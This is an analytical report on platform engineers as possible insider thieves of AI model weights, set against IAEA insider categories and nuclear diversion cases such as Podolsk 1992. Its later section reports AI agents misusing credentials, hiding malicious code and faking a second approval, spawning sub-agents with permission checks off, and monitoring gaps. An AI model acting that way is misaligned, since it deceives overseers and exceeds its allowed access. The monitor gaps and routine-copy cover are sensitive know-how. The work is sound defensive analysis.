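# Infrastructure and ML Platform Engineers as Possible Insider Thieves of Model Weights

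## What an active non-violent insider is, and why platform engineers fit the description

Companies that develop large AI models employ platform engineers to run the chip clusters that train the models, the storage for the results, the identity systems that control access, and the pipelines that deliver finished models to customers. These engineers routinely copy model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. An engineer who copies weight files for the company could therefore also copy them for himself, and the unauthorized copy may look much like the authorized ones to anyone who checks.

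Nuclear facilities have long faced a similar problem because some of their staff must handle plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes security guidance for its member states, uses the term "active non-violent insider" for an insider who steals by stealth or deceit, without force. The term is part of a method for testing a site's protection, and it comes with an assumption about how such a thief behaves that needs careful examination when the target is a file.

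### Weights, checkpoints, clusters and pipelines

Training a model means adjusting its weights repeatedly, often for weeks or months. The training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals so that a crash doesn't wipe out the work. One of the last checkpoints usually becomes the model that the company deploys. Training runs on a cluster of thousands of chips, which management software coordinates so that they work much like one machine. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), on the indictment of a Google engineer, describes Google's Cluster Management System as the "brain" that organizes and ranks tasks in its data centres and assigns them to chips. After training, a chain of programs called a deployment pipeline tests a checkpoint, converts it into a form that runs efficiently, and installs it on the servers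 that answer users.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the think tank RAND, said that a thief would want the weights because they embody the chips, data and research that went into training. He cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would still need some hardware, some skill and perhaps details of the model's architecture, but Nevo thought these were minor next to the cost of producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a rich company. A lone engineer would have a harder time using a stolen frontier model, so the more likely danger is that they would sell it or hand it over.

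Theft also strips away the developer's safeguards. A developer can monitor what customers ask through its API, the interface that carries their requests to the model, and can cut them off, but it can't do either to a thief who runs the model on his own machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely. The loss is also permanent for practical purposes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists copying out weights among the main harms that insiders with privileged access can cause, since it takes the model out of the developer's control. Newer models reduce a stolen model's commercial value, but Nevo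 replied that a model capable of helping with something terrible remains capable of it after its developer has moved on to newer ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, but Nevo pointed out that Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. The worry about platform engineers is therefore based on what their position allows them to do and on thefts of other things.

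### The IAEA's definitions

The IAEA's current terms come from its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), which revised a 2008 guide. The agency defines an insider as "an individual with authorized access" to nuclear material, to associated facilities or activities, or to sensitive information, who could commit or help to commit a criminal or intentional unauthorized act. The word "could" means that a person meets the definition as soon as they have access, whatever they intend. The agency uses a separate term, insider adversary, for someone who acts with awareness, intent and motivation.

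Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Access includes physical entry and remote access to computer systems. Authority is the right to carry out operations and sometimes to direct other employees. Knowledge ranges from slight to expert, and may include how to get around the protection. One of these can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who can barely enter the plant but could divert material with a counterfeit delivery order. These advantages also let an insider choose the weakest target and the best moment, such as a maintenance period, and spread the act over a long time.

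The guide then sorts insiders by what they do:

- An unwitting insider has no bad intent. An adversary exploits him without his noticing, for example through a link in a disguised email that hands over his login.
- A passive insider gives information to another adversary and takes no other part.
- An active non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit to carry out the act or to make it easier. He may steal material himself, or he may disable an alarm, ignore one, or open a door for somebody else.
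- An active violent insider will do the same things and is also willing to use force against people. The agency notes that a non-violent insider may turn violent as circumstances change.

Theft can be abrupt or protracted. In abrupt theft, the insider takes the target, or a significant quantity of material, in one act. In protracted theft, he repeatedly takes quantities too small for material accounting or physical protection to detect. He may carry out each portion immediately or hide the portions on site and remove them together later. Both patterns make sense for weights, since a person could move a checkpoint in a single transfer or in pieces.

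### What the categories are for

No site can protect itself against every conceivable attacker, so someone has to specify which ones it must defend against. In nuclear security, this is often done with a design basis threat, a document describing the insiders and outsiders against whom a site designs and tests its protection. In the procedure described in a 2021 IAEA guide, authorities in each state collect intelligence and records of past incidents, screen out threats that are not credible, and characterize the remaining adversaries. The operator must then show that its protection works against them. Threats too severe for the operator to handle alone are classed as "beyond the design basis", and the state plans its own response to those. For lower-risk material, the state can use a simpler document, a representative threat statement, from which the regulator writes fixed rules.

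In these statements, adversaries may apply for a job or contract to gain access and exploit it later, or they may be existing staff who develop bad intentions after years of working in good faith.

This procedure uses the insider categories first as profiles in the threat statement and then as characters in test scenarios. The IAEA advises operators to pair a target with a defined insider, write out every action that person would need to take and where, and list the protective measures the person would encounter. Evaluators then judge the combined effect of detection, delay and response. An AI developer could pair the newest checkpoint of an unreleased model with a storage administrator who works alone and by stealth. If the list of measures is empty, the developer has found a weakness without waiting for a theft.

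These tests are harder than tests against burglars for two reasons. An insider can take steps in any order over months, so a timeline from fence to vault may not apply. Insiders can also collude, which is the harder problem because the possible combinations of people with different access, authority and knowledge multiply quickly. The IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion, such as compartmentalization and surveillance, instead of every combination.

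AI security has a loose counterpart to the design basis threat in the work of Nevo's team at RAND, which sorted attackers into five grades of capability and put insiders in the third, together with cybercrime syndicates. Nevo conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups differ a great deal. They share a grade because both can be expected to get past a first line of defence, syndicates by using unpublished software flaws and insiders by already being inside, and because defending against them takes similar measures at a similar cost.

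### Detection is tolerable, identification is not

According to the IAEA, an active non-violent insider would probably break off the act if he faced a high probability of identification. The agency writes that he "might risk being detected but would likely not risk being identified". Detection here means that somebody notices an irregularity, such as an alarm or a discrepancy in the records, while identification means that somebody knows who caused it.

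An active non-violent insider therefore counts as neutralized once the site has identified him, whereas guards must stop a violent insider's attack for good. For evaluators, this makes an ordinary measure, such as a record that ties an action to one named person, as valuable as a locked door, provided that the insider knows about it and believes someone will read it in time.

The assumption is weakest on "in time" when the target is a file. If a nuclear site identifies the thief a day late, there is still an object to find, and the IAEA's protective measures include locating and recovering the material. If an AI developer identifies the thief a day late, there may already be copies it cannot recover. For weights, then, the assumption is useful before the copy leaves, as a deterrent or a prompt to intervene, but is of very little use afterwards.

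The IAEA's prediction may also not apply to some people at all. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some countries jail or torture relatives to force cooperation, and an engineer under that kind of pressure may fear being caught less than refusing. Someone who has already arranged a new job and a flight may also be less afraid of being caught. The IAEA lists coercion among insiders' motives, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego, and it hedges its prediction with "likely".

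Recent cases fit the description of an insider who tries to avoid being identified, though court cases can show little about insiders who gave up or were never found. In the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Staff found it two days later, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The allegation concerns conversations, and Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quoted OpenAI as having "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* (2026), his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he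 was charged under a recording statute and not accused of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

### Why platform engineers fit

An engineer who administers storage or clusters can hold all three of the IAEA's advantages. He has access to the systems where checkpoints are stored, authority to start large transfers as part of his assigned work, and knowledge of which events are logged and which trigger an alert. Many colleagues have only one or two of these. A researcher may know which checkpoint is best but have no right to move it, and an executive may have the authority to order a copy without knowing where the file is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, makes the general point that insiders start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems, so they can skip the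 elaborate intrusion that an outsider would need.

A passive insider only gives outsiders information, such as which team holds the keys or when a training run will finish, and almost anyone on the payroll could do that. An active insider takes part in the theft, which requires rights over the files or over the controls around them. Anthropic drew a related line in 2025, when it separated "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access to systems that process weights. The IAEA's active category is a little broader than people who can read the weights, because it includes those who let others in. An engineer who runs the identity system may never have opened a checkpoint but could give someone else permission to, and an engineer who maintains the logs could switch one off. The test scenarios should include both engineers.

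The closest real case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer indicted in 2024. His job writing software for Google's supercomputing data centres gave him access to confidential information on the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). According to evidence at trial, he moved more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He took designs for the infrastructure that trains and serves models but, as far as the charges show, no weights.

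In the IAEA's terms this was protracted theft by an active non-violent insider. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Ding took steps to get past Google's data-loss controls, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The timing shows the weakness of identifying an insider late. Ding was arrested in March 2024, ten months after the last upload in the indictment, and by then he had also downloaded the files to his own computer.

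None of this is a reason to suspect any particular engineer. According to the IAEA, an insider can hold any position from the highest to the lowest, and the term also covers vendors, contractors and even inspectors with periodic access. Platform engineers stand out because their access rights make them worth approaching. Nevo described recruiters who build a story around what the target already believes, for instance that AI should be open to everyone, then ask for small favours and later use them for blackmail. Mint reported that OpenAI has warned staff about such approaches in training sessions, including a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes another route, in which state-backed applicants obtain remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Even if all of a developer's engineers are honest,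 an attacker who takes over one of their logins gets the same rights without recruiting anyone.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a rough calculation of the risk. Suppose a company has 50 employees with full read access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. The 2% is an illustration and may well be far too pessimistic. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%, which is still a lot for something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Cutting the group from 50 people to 10 at the original 98% lowers the risk from 64% to about 18%, and the company can do that without judging how trustworthy any of them is.

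## What platform engineers can reach, from training run to deployed model

A developer that wants to cut the number of people with access to its model weights from 50 to 10 first has to know who they are. Staff who open weight files in their daily work are easy to list. Engineers who run the storage, the login system or the deployment code are easier to miss, although many of them could give themselves the same access. Both groups work along the path that the weights take from the training cluster to the servers that handle customer requests.

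Developers publish little about how they divide this work. The stages below follow common engineering practice, but a company may merge some of them or split access rights more finely.

### The life of a weight file

The weights start out in the memory of the training chips. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a slice, and the training program saves the slices together as a checkpoint. A full checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone because it also includes the optimizer state, a set of running averages that lets training resume where it stopped. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and a common training method adds two four-byte averages per weight, or another 8 terabytes. RAND (2024) likewise assumed that a frontier model's weights need terabytes of storage.

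Researchers usually launch the run, and cluster engineers keep it going by replacing failed machines and restarting the job from its last checkpoint. The job accesses storage through a service account, a login for a program instead of a person. This account needs permission to write checkpoints and to read them for restarts. Any engineer who can start jobs under the account can use its permissions, even if their own account has no read access. Engineers with administrator rights on the machines can usually also read whatever the machines hold in memory.

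Storage engineers manage checkpoints after they are saved. They move older ones from fast disks beside the cluster to cheaper bulk storage, copy the important ones to a second site and delete those that nobody needs. This requires rights to read, copy, move and delete files, and usually the right to set which accounts may open which folders. Much of the copying is automatic. An engineer writes a replication rule with a source and a destination, and the storage service copies the files. The engineer may never open a file, so a list of people with read access would leave out someone who can choose where the weights go.

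Meanwhile, researchers test the promising checkpoints and fine-tune them, for example to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. Every round of fine-tuning writes new checkpoints, so one model soon has many versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed more than a dozen Claude releases. It also covered a version for national security customers, models that customers had fine-tuned, and models that only Anthropic used. Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that seemed to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released one. A model kept private still goes through most of the same steps, because its weights have to be stored, converted and loaded onto machines that run it.

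Most people at this stage don't need the weights file itself. RAND pointed out that developers use weights constantly but that most uses don't require "flexible read access to the full weights". An evaluator needs the model's answers, which an interface can supply. A fine-tuning program has to read and write the weights, but the researcher who launched it only needs to use the result. A developer could therefore take read access away from most of its researchers with modest drawbacks. Platform engineers are a harder case because they build and maintain the interface, which means working on the systems beneath it.

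Before the model can serve customers, deployment engineers convert it. The conversion program leaves out the optimizer state, often rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, and cuts them into slices that fit the serving chips. A developer that serves a model on several makes of chip needs a converted copy for each. The program needs permission to read the original and write the copies. The engineers need permission to change the program, which gives them nearly the same access unless someone reviews their changes. Converted copies run without the training software, so they would be the most convenient form for a thief.

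Deployment engineers then enter the finished version in the model registry, which lists each version's location and approval status. Serving machines check the registry for which version to load, and in many designs the registry also gives them permission to download it. Registry administrators can add versions, approve them, and decide which machines and people may download them.

Serving a model spreads its weights more widely than any other stage. Every group of servers that answers users holds a complete copy, and a popular model needs many groups. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and offered its national security version on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. RAND noted that customers expect a model to be online all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that run it. On-call reliability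 engineers respond to server failures at any hour. They need rights to restart servers and reinstall versions, and sometimes to log in to a faulty machine to investigate.

The storage team keeps backups so that a fire or a mistaken deletion can't destroy a finished model, and these backups outlast the other copies. A backup system has to read everything it protects, and its operators need permission to restore copies to a new location in case the original is gone. If nobody has applied newer, stricter access rules to old backups, an engineer who can't access the current model may still be able to restore the previous one.

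### Six roles and their rights

The table lists the access rights each role needs for its work when a developer has made no special effort to divide them. Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold three of these roles.

| Role | Ordinary work | Direct rights over the weights | Control over other people's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | Keeps training and serving machines running; schedules jobs | Can usually read what the machines hold, through administrator rights | Decides which jobs run and under which accounts |
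| Storage engineer | Moves, replicates, backs up and deletes checkpoints | Read, copy, move, delete, restore | Sets folder permissions and replication rules |
| Identity engineer | Manages logins, groups and roles | Often none | Grants and removes access for everyone, including colleagues and himself |
| Deployment engineer | Converts models, runs the registry, installs new versions | Read originals, write converted copies | Changes code that runs under accounts with read access; approves registry entries |
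| Network engineer | Connects clusters, sites and cloud providers | Usually none, since traffic between sites is normally encrypted | Decides which machines can reach each other and the outside, and sets any cap on outgoing data |
| On-call reliability engineer | Repairs outages at any hour | Temporary but often broad access to serving machines | May hold emergency rights that skip normal approval or suspend a faulty control |

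### Reading the weights and controlling who may read them

The difference between the last two columns matters a good deal for defence. A storage engineer who can read a checkpoint already has the access a thief would need inside the company. Identity and deployment engineers may not be able to read the weights directly, but their control over the enforcement system lets them gain access in one extra step. An identity engineer can add an account to the group that may open the checkpoint folder, and a deployment engineer can change a program that already has permission to read the file.

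That extra step helps the defender a little. A storage engineer's unauthorized read may look like any of his other reads, but granting access leaves an entry in the identity system's log, and changing a program leaves a record of who changed it. These records help less if the engineer grants access thirty times a week, and not at all if he also runs the logs.

A developer can count the people who could take the weights by drawing access rights as a network. Each person, account and program is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the rights at the first are enough to obtain the rights at the second. Anyone with an unbroken path to the weights could take them. At a hypothetical company, 12 engineers can read the weights directly, five others administer identities, another eight can change the deployment code without review, and another four can restore backups. A list of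 readers would therefore omit 17 of the 29 people who could take the weights. With Nevo's illustrative 98% confidence in each person, counting all 29 raises the estimated chance of at least one leak from about 22% to about 44%. Such omissions are common in large computer systems, where permissions accumulate over the years and nobody has a reason to trace them.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) cites the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department. Childs used his legitimate administrator access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city administrative control over parts of it. He stole nothing, so the case is only a partial parallel to weight theft. It does show that whoever runs an enforcement system can use it against their employer, even without holding any secret files.

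Developers do check some changes to these systems. In February, Anthropic required a human to review code before it entered the shared codebase. It also ran automatic tests on new infrastructure code, for instance to confirm that two machines that should never exchange traffic still couldn't. Such a test would catch a network engineer who quietly opened a route between them, unless he could also edit the test. A later section covers how to split the rights in the table so that no role has a complete path.

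### Why ordinary work looks like theft

Many security controls detect acts that nobody should be doing, such as logging in from an unknown laptop or running a program that isn't on the approved list. These controls work well against outsiders, who have to do something forbidden to get in. A platform engineer who copies weights for himself may not do anything forbidden until the last step, if at all.

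During a migration, when a company moves its data from one storage system to another, an engineer reads every checkpoint in bulk and writes it to a previously empty location, often at night to avoid slowing down the researchers. If his task covers 40 checkpoints and he copies 41, or copies one of them twice, he uses the same rights and tools for the extra copy as for the others. Only someone with the list of 40 could notice it. Anthropic expects that staff who watch running jobs would notice one that uses an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth, but those staff expect a large outflow during a migration.

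Replication routinely raises the same difficulty, since a growing developer keeps adding sites and copying weights to them. Outages make it worse, because engineers then have good reason to act first and explain later. Someone with emergency rights may log in to a serving machine at three in the morning, suspend a network rule that seems to be causing the failure, and copy a model to a healthy region. A reviewer the next day would find a suspended rule, a large transfer and a plausible explanation. The explanation would nearly always be true, and most reviewers stop reading closely after a few hundred like it.

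An authorized copy differs from an unauthorized one in that somebody asked for it and it went where it was supposed to go, and permissions don't show either fact. Anthropic's February report describes an AI monitor that looks for this kind of mismatch by comparing the stated purpose of a code change with its actual effects. The company said the monitor was mainly useful for infrastructure code, since researchers merge their code into the shared codebase less consistently. Because the monitor checks code changes, it could miss a transfer that an engineer starts by hand, which may involve no code change.

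### Cloud and data-centre staff

Developers rent much of their hardware, so some of the people with comparable access rights work for other companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) notes that US cloud providers supply the infrastructure for many frontier developers. A provider's engineers run the storage service and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Both operate beneath the developer's identity system, which controls what the developer's staff can access but not what the provider's staff can.

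If only the developer holds the encryption keys, the provider's storage engineers can't read the files they handle. But the serving machine has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, and the provider's administrators may be able to reach that memory unless the hardware prevents it. Data-centre technicians can handle the machines and remove a drive, but they seldom have logins, and an encrypted drive is of little use to them. The provider's staff come closest to the level of access that the developer's own platform engineers have when they combine physical access with administrator rights, or when the developer lets the provider manage its keys.

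The number of such people grows as developers sign up more providers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers with varying security maturity. Each new provider also requires another migration. Whether these employees count as the developer's "insiders" is disputed, but a provider's administrator who can reach the weights poses the same problem either way.

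### How many people hold this access

No leading developer appears to have published the number of people who can read its weights, let alone the larger number who have some way to get to them. Anthropic has come closest to defining the group. Its "sophisticated insiders" include anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights, but its February report didn't say how many there were. Total headcount doesn't help much, because although Mint reported that the leading companies had quickly added thousands of employees, most of them presumably can't open a checkpoint.

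Developers do publish counts of other kinds of access. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, roughly 50,000 workers at outside vendors used Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 through a channel that lacked the usual filters against biological misuse. Using a model is very different from holding its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key that let them reach a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They got answers from the model but never its weights, and Anthropic could cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

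Public complaints about security at OpenAI concern information more than weights. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites unnamed sources who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. One of them said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, but gave no number. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Weights are easier to confine than technical details. According to a later RAND report, a company can centralize weights on secured servers, while insights about how to build models also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. But a platform engineer with broad access to code would still learn a lot about where the weights are and which programs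 are allowed to read them.

Staffing gives a rough idea of the minimum. A team that answers alarms day and night usually needs six to eight people so that nobody is on call too often. If each of the six roles in the table has one such team, and nobody has divided the rights, the group comes to between 36 and 48 people before any cloud staff, close to the 50 in Nevo's example. The real number could be much higher or lower, because a large developer may have several teams per role and a strict one may let only a handful of people hold rights at any moment. Still, a developer could end up with a few dozen such people through normal staffing alone.

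### AI agents that hold engineers' rights

AI agents now do some of this work without a person involved. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's engineers wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that this level of access was now "routine". In February 2026 the company was already using Claude in model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without a human operator.

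Agents also write the code that runs the pipelines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the August risk report's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Elsewhere, Anthropic reported that the number of merges per day had grown more than tenfold. Human review of infrastructure changes is one of the few checks on deployment engineers. Reviewers therefore have many more changes to cover, and each one probably gets less attention than before.

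Anthropic's supervision of individual commands looked weak in February. Claude Code, its coding agent, usually asks the user before it runs a command that isn't on the user's list of permitted ones. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, most likely because nearly all the commands were harmless and users had stopped being careful. Most users approved code changes and simple commands automatically. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor also examined at least 10% of edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarized. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic hadn't tested the whole process from the agent's action to the human reader.

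By August, Anthropic sampled 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, according to figures ai.rud.is took from the second report. Anthropic also conceded that monitoring didn't cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to switch it off. About 50 sessions a week reached a human reviewer.

Whether an agent adds insiders depends on whose login it uses. An agent that works under an engineer's credentials adds no one to the list of insiders and has no rights that the engineer lacks. But it gives attackers a way to use those rights, by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The engineer then becomes something like the IAEA's unwitting insider, without having clicked on anything. An agent with its own service account is a new entry on the list, and so is everyone who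 can give it tasks. If 200 employees can send requests to an agent that can read the weights, all 200 have a possible path to the weights, limited only by what the agent refuses to do and what its software blocks.

Agents themselves sometimes misuse their access. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with their normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs the models took action against real targets. In the most serious, an agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. The target was a public project, not a developer's cluster, but the agent still faked the approval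 by a second person that many controls rely on.

In a memo for the US government, Pistillo and colleagues argue that models with authorized access are "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders, and that most insider rules miss them because the rules refer to "a person". They seem right about the rules, and a developer that counts only employees will undercount its insiders. But equating models with human insiders goes too far. Much of the evidence that models misbehave deliberately comes from contrived tests, as they acknowledge, and threats of dismissal or arrest can't be expected to work on a model as they do on an engineer.

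Agents may do more harm to attribution than to the count. The IAEA's assumption about the active non-violent insider depends on his fear that a record will tie the act to him. When an agent acts under an engineer's login, the log shows the engineer's name whether he ordered the copy, the agent misunderstood him, or a stranger's planted text misled the agent. This gives a guilty engineer an excuse and may put an innocent one under suspicion. When the agent has its own login, the log shows the agent's name, and investigators need its transcript to find out who gave it the task.

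According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a transcript. Copying a checkpoint would not have deleted anything, so it might have gone unnoticed.

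Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the permission bypass. At the end of August 2026, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It is harder to stop an engineer who administers the systems that run those agents from deliberately running an unmonitored one.

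## How weight theft compares with diversion of nuclear material

In the nuclear industry, diversion means taking material out of its authorized use, which an employee can do without breaking into anything. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn which protections work against such employees. Some of those protections depend on physical properties of uranium that files don't have.

### Operators, custodians and accountants

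Process operators run the equipment that dissolves, mixes or machines uranium and plutonium. They work with the material directly, often as a powder or liquid, and know from experience how much of it gets stuck in the equipment. Their position is most like that of a cluster engineer.

A vault custodian issues containers, takes them back and records each movement, much as a storage engineer does with checkpoints. The IAEA advises sites to document who may remove material from a vault and when, and how the site will authorize and record each removal.

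A nuclear material accountant keeps the records of how much material each part of a site should contain. He may never handle the material, but he can falsify the records that would reveal a loss. The closest match at an AI developer is an engineer who runs the logging systems.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, required certain holders of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) to describe, by December 1985, every job in which one person could steal or divert it. This includes people who could do so alone, with a helper who lacks NRC access authorization, or by directing or coercing someone else into helping. An AI developer could draw up most of a similar list for model weights by tracing access rights. It would also need to add managers who can order a storage engineer to copy the weights.

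### The material balance

Nuclear material accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator divides the site into material balance areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, staff measure what is actually there. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the calculation, which in plain words is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

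The first three terms add up to the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there, and closing stock is the amount staff find. The NRC describes comparing the two as one of the primary means of detecting theft or diversion.

If an area contains only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and staff should investigate any other result. Powders and liquids rarely give exactly zero, since scales are imperfect and some material stays behind in pipes and ducts. Accountants therefore estimate the standard error, the typical size of the combined measurement errors, and raise an alarm only if the difference is larger than those errors are likely to produce.

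Suppose a plant starts the month with 120 kg of uranium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg, so its books show 125 kg. An operator has taken 100 g, and the measurement at the end of the month is 124.9 kg. If the standard error is 200 g and the plant sets its alarm at twice that, the missing 100 g is far below the 400 g needed to set it off. Measurement error could still set off the alarm by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the theft raises the chance of an alarm that month from about 2% to about 7%.

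After a year, the operator has 1.2 kg. Adding up the months helps the accountants, because random errors partly cancel and thefts don't. If the errors are independent from month to month, the standard error of a twelve-month total is 200 g × √12, or about 690 g, which puts the alarm at nearly 1.4 kg. The year's loss is just below that. The alarm level rises with each month added, and the total loss reaches it only after 16 months, at 1.6 kg. In practice, accountants can do somewhat better, because each closing measurement is also the next month's opening one, so its error drops out of the running total. But a scale that always reads slightly high will distort their results every month.

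Even a large discrepancy in nuclear material records doesn't show what caused it. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of smuggling cases from the former Soviet Union, describes a case that a Russian regulator reported in 2001, in which the amount of material a site received didn't match the amount on the shipping document. The cause could have been a theft on the way, a theft at the sending site with a forged document, or a bookkeeping mistake.

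### Podolsk, 1992

In the first serious case in Potter and Sokova's review, an employee of the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium between May and September 1992. The uranium was enriched to 90% in the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Russian police stopped him at the town's railway station on 9 October while investigating something else.

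The employee was Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer who had worked at Luch for more than 25 years. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a Sandia National Laboratories analysis, counts 25 to 30 small thefts, made while colleagues were out of the room. Luch accepted an "irretrievable loss" of up to 3% of its material, which Camp calls unusually high, and Smirnov took about 1%. On those figures, he could have taken around 4.5 kg before the records showed an unusual loss.

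Smirnov told the American television series Frontline in 1996 that he also weighed the uranium and accounted for it himself. His colleagues lost some material in handling, but he worked neatly and kept the difference. There were no radiation detectors at the exits, and nobody searched his bag. He stopped when he thought he had taken 1,200 g, the amount in a newspaper story about another theft, but investigators later measured 1,538 g.

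Sources disagree about how long Smirnov stole material and why he was arrested. He remembered stealing for three and a half months, while Potter and Sokova's dates cover about five. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says he was arrested on suspicion of stealing equipment from Luch, but Smirnov said the police were after neighbours who had stolen batteries from their own factory and he happened to be standing with them. None of these accounts credits the accounting system or the guards with discovering the theft.

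Smirnov fits the IAEA's description of an active non-violent insider quite well. He was willing to take risks because he thought nobody would connect a loss with him. "Who would suspect me?" he asked Frontline. He hoped to earn about $500, roughly two years' salary, and wanted a refrigerator and a stove. The court gave him three years' probation.

Potter and Sokova found ten significant trafficking cases from 1992 to 1995. In most of them, an employee in severe financial difficulty acted alone and was bad at finding buyers. These cases include only thieves who were caught, and Potter and Sokova warn that they are probably unrepresentative. In a later Russian case, security services reported stopping an organized group of employees in 1998 before they could remove 18.5 kg of nuclear material. Baweja, Dunning and Rogers (2025), in *Enhancing Nuclear and Radiological Security in Polarized Times*,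 repeat a finding that every successful theft of nuclear or radioactive material with known circumstances involved an insider. In their own data, insiders were involved in only 5 of 69 nuclear or radiological events, but that data covers violent plots, including ones that never got far, and leaves out purely financial crimes like Smirnov's.

### Copying leaves no shortage

The same balance would not detect an engineer copying weights. Suppose a storage system starts the month with 40 checkpoints, receives three and deletes one, so the books show 42. An engineer copies one to his own account. At the end of the month there are still 42 checkpoints, and the difference is zero. Neither a recount nor a comparison of each file's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents, would reveal the theft, because copying leaves the original in place and unchanged.

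A nuclear inventory can reveal a theft years later. Russian inspectors who returned in 1997 to an institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, couldn't find about 2 kg of highly enriched uranium listed in the 1992 inventory, though they didn't know who had taken it or when. An AI developer couldn't detect the theft of copied weights by checking what was in its storage, because the originals would still be there.

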